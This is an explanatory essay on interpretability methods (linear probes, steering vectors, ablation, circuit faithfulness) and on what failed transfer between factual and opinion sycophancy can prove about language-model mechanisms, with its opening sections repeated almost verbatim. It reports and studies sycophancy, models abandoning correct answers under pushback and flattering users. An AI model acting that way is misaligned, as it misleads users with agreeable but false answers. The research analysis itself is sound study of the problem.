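# What failed transfer between behavior subtypes can and cannot prove about model mechanisms

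## What is a transfer test, and what would "distinct mechanisms" mean?

Researchers use a transfer test to try to learn whether two behaviors of an AI model that go by one name also have the same internal cause. They build a tool that detects or changes one behavior, then test it on the other. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

Sycophancy, for example, is a model's excessive agreement with a user, or flattery of one, usually at the expense of truth. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) divided it into two subtypes. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a user's false claim but gives way when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral but ends up endorsing the user's view. Baez and colleagues built tools on each subtype and tested them on the other.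 The tools transferred well in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and much less well in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concluded that Llama represents the two subtypes more distinctly than Gemma does.

How much such a result proves depends on what the tools measure, and on what one means by a distinct mechanism.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers a model computes as it processes a text are called its activations.

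Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the main pathway through these layers as a running total, the residual stream. Each component takes its input from the total and adds its output back in. After layer ℓ, the stream at a given token is

h_ℓ = h₀ + (the sum of all attention and MLP outputs from layers 1 to ℓ),

where h₀ is the vector the token started with. In small models h may have hundreds of entries, in large ones tens of thousands. That leaves room for separate channels. A component can put its output into one subspace of the stream (all the vectors one can make by combining a few chosen directions), and a later component that takes its input from a different subspace will not be affected by it.

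A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of these activations, and training it does not change the model. To train one, Baez and colleagues collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations for each subtype and each model, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each conversation. They then fitted a logistic regression, which learns a vector w, with one weight for each entry of h, and a constant b, so that the score w · h + b is high for sycophantic conversations and low for the rest.

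Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the rate of hits against the rate of false alarms as the cut-off varies. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if every score on a new dataset shifts up by the same amount. A badly placed cut-off therefore can't explain a low AUC on new data.

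Steering vectors use similar data for a different purpose. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used the common recipe, known as difference-in-means. Take n⁺ activations from examples that show the behavior and n⁻ from examples that do not, average each set, and subtract:

w = (1/n⁺) Σ h⁺ − (1/n⁻) Σ h⁻.

While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αw. A positive α should make the behavior more frequent and a negative α less frequent. The researcher measures success by how much the rate of the behavior changes as α changes.

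Researchers compare two such vectors using cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A probe measures what an outsider can read out of a model's activations, while steering measures what changes when someone intervenes on them. The two can give different results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that activations may hold leftover information from earlier processing that a probe can find but nothing downstream uses. They also count it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property, a caution that applies when a transferred probe scores badly. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*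 (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-70B, the best direction for decoding the type of step the model was taking was not the best direction for controlling its use of tools.

### Ablation and circuits

The other way to intervene is ablation, which means removing or neutralizing part of the network and seeing what changes. The crudest version sets the part's activations to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are rarely zero in normal use, so zeroing them can put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach, and the resulting damage may be poor evidence of what the part normally does. Replacing an activation with its average over a dataset is less disruptive. Activation patching instead uses the value the same part takes on another real input.

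One can also ablate a single direction w by subtracting from h its component along w: h − ((h · w)/|w|²) w. If the behavior collapses, the model was probably relying on something along w. If the behavior survives, the model may still have been relying on it, since a redundant copy or another pathway may have taken over, as Barez and colleagues note.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behavior on a task. Take one of the tasks that Hanna and colleagues studied, in which the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. They run the model on that sentence but feed every connection outside the candidate circuit with activations from a corrupted sentence, "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit has captured what matters. The score for this is faithfulness,

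F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the full model's performance, m_C the circuit's, and m_∅ the performance when everything is corrupted. Suppose performance is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones, and the full model gets 0.80, the corrupted one −0.80, and the circuit 0.56. Then F is 1.36/1.60, or 0.85. That happens to be the threshold Hanna and colleagues set: they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of performance. Circuits of this kind generally hold no more than 5% of a model.

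### The two-by-two test

In a full transfer test between subtypes A and B, researchers build one tool from each subtype and try each tool on both subtypes, which gives four results.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Built on A | in-domain | transfer, A to B |
| Built on B | transfer, B to A | in-domain |

The tool can be a probe, a steering vector or a circuit. Each tool must first work on its own subtype, because otherwise it has nothing to transfer. There are then three possible outcomes: both tools transfer, neither does, or only one does (for example, the tool from A works on B but the tool from B fails on A). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits from superficially different versions of the same task and found that 86 of 136 pairs transferred in one direction only.

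Whether transfer "fails" is a matter of degree and depends on which scores are compared. Baez and colleagues measure how much a probe's score drops from its own subtype to the other, which is a comparison along a row of the table. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* compares the other subtype's circuit with the test subtype's own circuit on the same test set, which is a comparison down a column. If B is harder to classify than A, a probe trained on A will score lower on B even when no probe could do better there, a problem the column comparison avoids.

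From the table, researchers often move to a conclusion about the model. Written out, the reasoning is this:

1. A tool built on subtype A works on A.
2. The same tool fails, or does much worse, on subtype B.
3. If the model produced A and B by the same mechanism, a tool that works on A would work on B.
4. Therefore the model produces A and B by distinct mechanisms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Lines 1 and 2 are measurements. Only line 3 is contestable, and no transfer test checks it. Vennemeyer and colleagues state a version of line 3 for steering, writing that if one mechanism lies behind several sycophantic behaviors, "perturbing one direction should influence them all." Baez and colleagues state a version for probes, saying that if the subtypes share linear representations, each probe should separate both datasets well. They also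 borrow a standard from cognitive science called double dissociation, which requires showing that two processes can be impaired independently.

Taken strictly, line 3 means that failed transfer in one direction is enough to prove separate mechanisms, even if transfer succeeds in the other. Few people would interpret one-way transfer that way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* allows two interpretations of it, that one mechanism may contain the other or that the two may be distinct and partly overlap.

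### Four claims under one phrase

Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organization of activations, representational units, or the transformations applied to them that together produce a behavior. This definition is sensible, but it is broad enough that "A and B have distinct mechanisms" can mean at least four different things.

- *Different directions.* The vector that separates A from non-A in activation space points somewhere other than the vector for B. Cosine similarity measures this.
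- *Independent subspaces.* The model relies on one subspace for A and another for B, so that disrupting either harms only the behavior that depends on it.
- *Different components.* Different attention heads, MLPs or connections do the work. A common measure is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.
- *Different algorithms.* The model computes its answer by different steps, as a person might add two numbers by counting up or by recalling the sum.

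Baez and colleagues mostly write about representations, which is closest to the claim about directions, but their conclusion calls the result "a mechanistic dissociation." Moving from a claim about directions to one about mechanisms requires an argument, and a small example shows why.

Suppose a model's residual stream has only three entries, x, y and z, all normally zero. Later layers use only x, and a higher x makes the model agree more with the user. When the model gives in to the user on a fact, x rises by 1 and y by 3, because those replies happen to restate a number. When it gives in on an opinion, x rises by 1 and z by 3, because those replies happen to be in the first person. The entries y and z carry surface cues, which are features of wording or topic that correlate with the behavior in one dataset but don't help cause it.

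The difference-in-means vectors are (1, 3, 0) for facts and (1, 0, 3) for opinions. Their cosine similarity is 0.1, so the directions are nearly orthogonal. Yet both behaviors can share the same mechanism, in which one component writes x, one rule turns x into agreement, and setting x to zero stops both behaviors.

In this model, steering transfers perfectly but the probe does not. Adding either vector raises x by 1 whatever the topic. If each entry also varies at random between conversations, independently and with a standard deviation of 1, a probe along (1, 3, 0) gets an AUC of about 0.99 on facts and 0.59 on opinions.

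Ablation can also mislead here. Suppose researchers do not know that x is what matters, and use the formula above to remove the whole direction (1, 3, 0). Factual agreement disappears, because its shift lies entirely along that direction. For opinions, x falls only from 1 to 0.9. Removing (1, 0, 3) does the reverse. Each intervention looks selective, even though both behaviors depend on x.

Activations in real models have far more than three entries, which leaves much more room for different vectors to have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives the general argument. To a first approximation, adding a vector v to the activations changes the output by Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each entry. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ steer identically,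 although they can point in very different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath also built steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, by two methods in two models. The cosine similarities between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but their effects on the output differed only slightly. I would rely more on the algebra than on that experiment, because two vectors that both had very little effect would also differ only slightly in their effects.

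## What is a transfer test, and what would "distinct mechanisms" mean?

Researchers use a transfer test to investigate whether two related behaviors that go by one name also have the same cause inside an AI model, usually a large language model. They build a tool that detects or changes one behavior, then try it on the other.

Sycophancy, for example, is a model's excessive agreement with a user, or flattery, usually at the expense of truth. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) divided it into two subtypes. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a user's false claim and then gives way when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral and ends up endorsing the user's view. They built tools on each subtype and tested them on the other. The tools transferred well in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and much less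 well in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concluded that Llama represents the two subtypes more distinctly than Gemma does.

How much such a result proves depends on what the tools measure, and on what one means by a distinct mechanism.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers the model computes as it processes a text are called its activations.

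Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the main pathway through these layers as a running total, the residual stream. Each component takes its input from the total and adds its output back in. After layer ℓ, the stream at a given token is

h_ℓ = h₀ + (the sum of all attention and MLP outputs from layers 1 to ℓ),

where h₀ is the vector the token started with. In small models h may have hundreds of entries, in large ones tens of thousands. That leaves room for separate channels. A component can put its output into one subspace of the stream (all the vectors one can make by combining a few chosen directions), and a later component that takes its input from a different subspace will not respond to it.

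A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of these activations, without changing the model. Baez and colleagues collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations for each subtype and each model, and recorded the residual stream at the end of each conversation. They then fitted a logistic regression, which learns weights w, one for each entry of h, and a constant b, so that the score w · h + b is high for sycophantic conversations and low for the others.

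Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cut-off varies. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if every score on a new dataset shifts up by the same amount. A badly placed cut-off therefore cannot explain a low AUC on new data.

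Steering vectors use similar data for a different purpose. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used a common recipe, known as difference-in-means. Take n⁺ activations from examples that show the behavior and n⁻ from examples that do not, average each set, and subtract:

w = (1/n⁺) Σ h⁺ − (1/n⁻) Σ h⁻.

As the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αw. A positive α should make the behavior more frequent, and a negative α should make it less frequent. The researcher measures success by how much the rate of the behavior changes as α changes.

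Researchers compare two such vectors using cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A probe measures what can be read from a model's activations, while steering measures what changes when someone intervenes on them. The results can differ. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations may hold leftover information from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses, and a probe will still find it. They also consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property. This warning applies when a transferred probe scores badly. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation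 Steering* (2026) found a difference between probing and steering in Llama-3.1-70B, where the direction that best revealed what type of step the model was taking was not the one that best controlled its use of tools.

### Ablation and circuits

Ablation, the other way to intervene, removes or neutralizes part of the network to see what changes. The crudest version sets the part's activations to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations are seldom zero in normal use, so zeroing them can push the model into a state it would never otherwise reach, and the resulting damage may be weak evidence of what the part was for. Replacing an activation with its average over a dataset disturbs the model less. Activation patching goes further and substitutes the value the same part takes on another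 real input.

One can also ablate a single direction w by subtracting from h its component along w, which gives h − ((h · w)/|w|²) w. If the behavior collapses, the model was probably relying on something along w. But the behavior can survive even if the model was relying on w, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve it.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behavior on a task. In one of the tasks that Hanna and colleagues studied, the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. They run the model on that sentence but feed every connection outside the candidate circuit with activations from a corrupted sentence, "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit has captured what matters. The score for this is faithfulness,

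F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the full model's performance, m_C the circuit's, and m_∅ the performance when everything is corrupted. Suppose performance is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones, and the full model gets 0.80, the corrupted one −0.80, and the circuit 0.56. Then F is 1.36/1.60, or 0.85. That is also the threshold in their study, which looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of performance. Circuits of this kind generally hold no more than 5% of a model.

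### The two-by-two test

In a full transfer test between subtypes A and B, researchers build one tool from each subtype and try each tool on both, which gives four results.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Built on A | in-domain | transfer, A to B |
| Built on B | transfer, B to A | in-domain |

The tool can be a probe, a steering vector or a circuit. Each tool is first tested on its own subtype, because a tool that fails there has nothing to transfer. The tools from subtypes A and B may then transfer in both directions, in neither, or in only one, where the tool from A works on B but the tool from B fails on A. One-way transfer can be common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits from superficially different versions of the same task and found that 86 of 136 pairs transferred in only one direction.

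Transfer can fail to different degrees, and whether it counts as failing also depends on which scores are compared. Baez and colleagues compare a probe's score on its own subtype with its score on the other, which is a comparison along a row of the table. The circuit comparison just mentioned goes down a column, comparing the circuit from the other subtype with the tested subtype's own circuit on the same test set. If B is harder to classify than A, a probe trained on A will score lower on B than on A even when no probe could do better on B. The column comparison avoids that problem.

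From the table, researchers often move to a conclusion about the model. Written out, the reasoning is this:

1. A tool built on subtype A works on A.
2. The same tool fails, or does much worse, on subtype B.
3. If the model produced A and B by the same mechanism, a tool that works on A would work on B.
4. Therefore the model produces A and B by distinct mechanisms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Lines 1 and 2 are measurements. Nearly everything open to dispute is in line 3, an assumption that the transfer test does not check. Vennemeyer and colleagues state a version of it for steering: if one mechanism underlies several sycophantic behaviors, "perturbing one direction should influence them all." Baez and colleagues' version for probes is that if subtypes share linear representations, each probe should separate both datasets well.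 They take their standard from cognitive science, where researchers look for a double dissociation, evidence that damage can impair either of two processes while leaving the other intact.

Taken strictly, line 3 makes one failed direction enough to prove separate mechanisms, even if transfer succeeds in the other direction. Few people would interpret one-way transfer that way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* allows two interpretations of it: one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be distinct and partly overlap.

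### Four claims under one phrase

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the way a model's activations, the units that represent concepts, or the transformations between them are organized to together produce a behavior. This definition is sensible, but it is so broad that "A and B have distinct mechanisms" can mean at least four different things.

- *Different directions.* The vector that separates A from non-A in activation space points somewhere other than the vector for B. Cosine similarity measures this.
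- *Independent subspaces.* The model relies on one subspace for A and another for B, so that disrupting either harms only the behavior that depends on it.
- *Different components.* Different attention heads, MLPs or connections do the work. A common measure is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.
- *Different algorithms.* The model computes its answer by different steps, as a person might add two numbers by counting up or by recalling the sum.

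Baez and colleagues mostly write about representations, which is closest to the claim about directions, but in their conclusion they call the result "a mechanistic dissociation." Going from a claim about directions to one about mechanisms requires an argument, as a small example shows.

Imagine a model whose residual stream has only three entries, x, y and z, all normally at zero. Later layers use only x, and the higher it is, the more the model agrees with the user. When the model gives in to the user on either a fact or an opinion, x rises by 1. On facts, y also rises by 3 because those replies happen to restate a figure. On opinions, z rises by 3, rather than y, because those replies happen to be in the first person. The entries y and z carry surface cues, which are features of wording or topic that accompany the behavior in one dataset but don't cause it.

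The difference-in-means vectors are (1, 3, 0) for facts and (1, 0, 3) for opinions. Their cosine similarity is 0.1, so the directions are nearly orthogonal. Yet the model can produce agreement the same way in both cases. One component can write x for both, one rule turns x into agreement, and setting x to zero stops both behaviors.

Steering transfers perfectly in this model because adding either vector raises x by 1 whatever the topic, but the probe does not transfer. If each entry also varies independently and at random between conversations, with a standard deviation of 1, a probe along (1, 3, 0) gets an AUC of about 0.99 on facts and 0.59 on opinions.

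Ablation can also mislead here. Suppose researchers don't know that both behaviors depend on x, and they remove the whole direction (1, 3, 0) with the formula above. Factual agreement disappears, because its shift lies entirely along that direction. For opinions, x falls only from 1 to 0.9. Removing (1, 0, 3) does the reverse. Each intervention looks selective even though both behaviors depend on the same variable.

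Activations in real models have far more than three entries, which leaves far more room for this. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives the general argument. To a first approximation, adding a vector v to the activations changes the output by Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each entry. If another vector v₀ has no effect (Jv₀ = 0), then v and v + v₀ steer identically, even though they can point in very different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath also built steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, by two different methods in two models. The cosine similarities between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, while their effects on the output differed little. The algebra is more persuasive than the experiment, because two vectors that both did very little would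 give the same result.

Different components can also implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a single task, in which the model sees a sequence like A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections. But the connections peculiar to one frequency band also helped on the other bands, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. The tests therefore detected no difference in computation between the circuits, though they would miss a specialization inside a single component.

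To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, each triggered by its own cue. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuits differed in function as well as structure. Copying and recall are different algorithms by design, so these models have "distinct mechanisms" in the strong sense.

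## What have transfer tests between kinds of sycophancy found?

Nobody designed the ways chatbots give in to users, so researchers have to infer how many there are. The most direct attempt is Baez and colleagues' comparison of factual and opinion sycophancy. They cite a 1988 book by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice for the standard of double dissociation. They write that meeting this standard in a language model means showing that intervening on one behavior "leaves the other intact."

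### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Each conversation in their dataset consists of an opening exchange, the user's pushback and the assistant's last reply. GPT-5-mini wrote the opening exchange, and the pushback was picked at random from a list of ten flat denials, such as "That's plain wrong." The model under study, Gemma or Llama, wrote only the last reply, so the position it defended or abandoned was never its own. GPT-5-mini then cut that reply down to the part that states a position, and GPT-5 labeled the conversation sycophantic, non-sycophantic or neither. A human annotator independently labeled 100 of the conversations and agreed with GPT-5 on 88% of them.

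The researchers started with 3,000 prompts per subtype and cut the results down to the balanced sets of 500 and 500. Before that cut, excluding unclear replies, Gemma had given in on 74% of the factual prompts and 26% of the opinion prompts, while Llama had given in on 34% and 44%. Gemma's behavior therefore differed more between the subtypes, even though its representations turned out to be more unified.

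The table gives the AUC of each probe, averaged over five random splits of the data. The combined probe was trained on half of each dataset.

| Probe trained on | Gemma, factual | Gemma, opinion | Llama, factual | Llama, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

All four in-domain probes score above 0.90. The transferred probes do almost as well in Gemma and much worse in Llama, but they do better than guessing in both models.

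### Two ways to measure the loss

Baez and colleagues measured the loss by comparing each probe's scores on facts and opinions. Gemma's factual probe falls from 0.98 on facts to 0.91 on opinions, a loss of 0.07, and its opinion probe falls from 0.93 on opinions to 0.87 on facts, a loss of 0.06. The loss looks small and about the same in both directions.

Facts are easier to classify than opinions in Gemma, so it is fairer to compare each transferred probe with the probe trained on the kind of sycophancy being tested.

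| Transfer | Loss against the probe's own in-domain score | Loss against the tested subtype's own probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual to opinion | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma, opinion to factual | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Llama, factual to opinion | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Llama, opinion to factual | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Against this baseline, transfer in Gemma looks uneven. On opinions, the factual probe scores only 0.02 below the opinion probe and 0.04 below the combined probe, which has the best score at 0.95. On facts, the opinion probe falls well short of the factual probe. The choice of baseline hardly matters for Llama, because its two in-domain scores are almost equal.

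Each test set had 100 conversations, and at that size an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. Averaging over five splits should roughly halve that error, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance, but a gap of 0.11 probably isn't. The second column offers some support for the idea that one of Gemma's two kinds of sycophancy, factual or opinion, contains the other. But the factual probe transfers better in Gemma and the opinion probe transfers better in Llama, so the asymmetry doesn't seem to reflect a general difference between factual and opinion sycophancy.

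### Steering

Baez and colleagues tried steering at the layers in the middle third of each model and chose the layer where in-domain vectors had the largest effect, which was layer 24 in Gemma and layer 16 in Llama. This slightly favors in-domain steering, because a transferred vector might have worked best at another layer.

In Gemma it made little difference. In-domain and transferred vectors alike changed the sycophancy rate by 63 to 82 percentage points over the range of coefficients, and the factual and opinion vectors had a cosine similarity of +0.84. In Llama the cosine was −0.11 and the effects were smaller and less even. Arranged by vector and by behavior, the changes in Llama's sycophancy rate, in percentage points, were these:

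| Vector built from | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual examples | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion examples | 11 | 59 |

Baez and colleagues compared the two vectors' effects on each behavior. Factual sycophancy changed by 22 points with its own vector and 11 with the opinion vector, while opinion sycophancy changed by 59 with its own vector and 19 with the factual vector. They correctly concluded that transfer steering was much less effective. But double dissociation concerns what else an intervention disturbs, so testing for it requires comparing each vector's effects on both behaviors. The opinion vector is selective, but the factual vector hardly is, since it changes opinion sycophancy almost as much as factual sycophancy. By the standard Baez and colleagues took from Shallice, the Llama result is at most half of a double dissociation. Even the opinion vector does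 not leave factual sycophancy intact, since it changes it half as much as the factual vector does.

These figures also give only the size of each effect, not its sign. A factual vector that raised both kinds of sycophancy would suggest that they share something, while one that raised factual sycophancy and lowered the other kind would suggest that they compete in some way. The conference's website still carries an older abstract, in which Baez and colleagues described Llama's representations as "more distinct and causally interfering." A table of steering slopes that seems to date from the same version gives −0.10 for transfer in both directions, but the in-domain slopes are only 0.01 and 0.02, so the vectors had nothing to transfer. Baez and colleagues have since replaced those results with the stronger in-domain effects above and no longer mention interference. They still suspect that spurious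 features of the dataset may explain why factual steering in Llama is weaker and less linear than the rest.

### What the authors checked

As one check, Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the replies alone, using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rarer ones. It reached AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on Gemma's factual and opinion replies, and 0.88 and 0.84 on Llama's. The activation probes' AUCs were at most 0.02 higher for Gemma, and 0.03 and 0.08 higher for Llama. The four sample conversations they publish, all from Gemma, show why the text alone can be enough to tell the replies apart. Gemma opens both sycophantic replies by telling the user that they are right to object, and both non-sycophantic ones with "Okay, I understand you disagree." A probe that tracked only such stock phrases would transfer very well, so surface cues could explain Gemma's success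 as well as Llama's failure.

They also trained probes to distinguish factual sycophancy from opinion sycophancy, and factual non-sycophancy from opinion non-sycophancy. The AUCs were 0.99 and 1.00 in Gemma and 1.00 for both in Llama. They take this to mean that the subtypes are "representationally distinct", but the probes also separate the subtypes in the model they call unified. This separation is weak evidence about whether the subtypes have the same cause. A conversation about the course of the Nile differs from one about museum curation in many ways unrelated to sycophancy, and a model can encode those differences while sycophancy shifts its activations in the same direction in both.

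In Llama, where the specialized probes transfer badly, the combined probe scores 0.92 on both subtypes with a single set of weights, matching each specialized probe on its own subtype. The subtypes may share a direction that the specialized probes missed, but a probe can also score this well by adding two unrelated cues together. Suppose we remove x from the three-entry model in the previous section, so that factual sycophancy raises only y, by 3, and opinion sycophancy raises only z, by 3. A probe that weighs y and z equally would get about 0.93 on both subtypes, even though they have no cue in common. The combined result does rule out the possibility that the two subtypes need opposite weights on the same entries.

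They also plotted the activations using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction along which two classes differ most relative to the spread within each. The direction separating sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies accounted for 84.7% of the variance in Llama and 0.1% in Gemma. Along the largest remaining axis, facts and opinions overlapped in Gemma and were further apart in Llama. The paper presents this as a third line of evidence, but it is the weakest. The plot shows only large differences, and the subtype probe had already separated facts from opinions almost perfectly in Gemma along some smaller axis. Also, if the plot shows the conversations used to fit it, a linear boundary could cleanly split nearly any labeling of them, because there were only 2,000 conversations per model and the activations have about 4,000 entries.

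Their main caveat is that subtle differences "likely remain" between the classes and between the datasets, even though they controlled for topic, first- and third-person messages, questions, the wording of the pushback, the number of turns, where the reply ends, and length. They think these differences limit how precisely anyone can measure the representations.

In Llama, a single vector built from both kinds of example reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%. Applying the two subtype vectors together, each with its own coefficient, reduced them to 9% and 7%. Both results exclude settings that produced too many replies the judge could not classify. Part of the gain probably comes from having a second coefficient to tune, because the single vector lies close to the plane that the other two span, and a search over a plane should do at least as well as a search along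 one line in it. Still, halving opinion sycophancy is useful to anyone who wants a less sycophantic Llama, whether or not the model has two mechanisms.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues divided the behavior differently, comparing *sycophantic agreement*, where the model echoes a user's false claim, with *genuine agreement*, where it echoes a true one, and *sycophantic praise*, where it flatters the user. A model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 shows sycophantic agreement, and if it also calls the user brilliant, it shows sycophantic praise too. Their sycophantic agreement is similar to what Baez and colleagues call factual sycophancy, but it takes place in a single turn.

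The researchers built nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple facts about subjects such as cities and translations. They varied independently whether the claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. Some of the fake users introduced themselves as mathematics professors, so that calling them brilliant for a subtraction could not pass as sincere. The researchers kept only questions to which the model knew the answer, because a model that agrees with a falsehood out of ignorance isn't being sycophantic. The model had to prefer the right answer to the next best by a factor of about 2.7, and to give it in at least 80% of 50 samples when nobody was suggesting an answer.

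The similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement changed with depth. In Qwen3-30B, the main model tested, the two were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose partway back from layer 30 on. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. A test at only one layer would have given a clear result that depended on which layer was chosen.

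Steering was also selective. The table shows each vector's average effect across all layers, in percentage points, first on the behavior it came from and then on whichever of the other two behaviors changed most.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

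The side effects are small except for the praise vector in Llama, which shifts agreement by 7.9 points, as much as the two agreement vectors shift their own targets. The unsteered models had almost no sycophantic agreement to reduce and no room for more genuine agreement, which limited the side effects that could be observed.

Vennemeyer and colleagues concluded that the three behaviors have separable representations and that one can steer each independently. For the two kinds of agreement, a simpler arrangement would give the same results. Suppose the residual stream has one direction, a, for whether the reply agrees with the user, and another at right angles to it, c, for whether the reply is correct. Sycophantic agreement is agreement without correctness, so in a balanced dataset its difference-in-means vector is proportional to a − c, and the one for genuine agreement is proportional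 to a + c. Their cosine is

(|a|² − |c|²) / (|a|² + |c|²).

In early layers, before the model has computed what is correct, the correctness signal c is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine falls to 0 once c is as strong as the agreement signal a. Steering with a − c can also affect the two kinds of agreement differently. When the user's claim is false, adding a and subtracting c both push the model toward echoing it. When the claim is true, adding a pushes toward the echo and subtracting c pushes away from it, so the effects cancel and genuine agreement is unchanged. Two general-purpose signals, one for agreeing and one for being right, can therefore imitate two separate mechanisms for agreement. The paper's more modest claim, that sycophancy is not a single feature, still holds, but its stronger claim that each behavior has its own mechanism does not follow.

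They also removed each behavior's subspace from the activations and tested whether the directions could still detect the three behaviors. Detection of a behavior fell to chance when they removed its own subspace and mostly survived when they removed the others, except in early layers, where removing one kind of agreement reduced detection of the other. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each subspace contains the direction used to detect its behavior. Removing the subspace therefore brings that direction's score to zero almost by construction, and directions at right angles to the subspace keep their scores for the same reason.

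The effects were smaller on harder material. In a set of 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time and with true claims 6.2% of the time. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered the first rate by 4.5 percentage points and the second by 0.2. These are relative falls of 9% and 3%, so the effect was selective, but not dramatically so. On SYCON-Bench, where a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns, adding the vector made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, 13 times the effect of the genuine-agreement vector. The two vectors' effects on how often the model reversed its stance differed by a factor of only 1.4.

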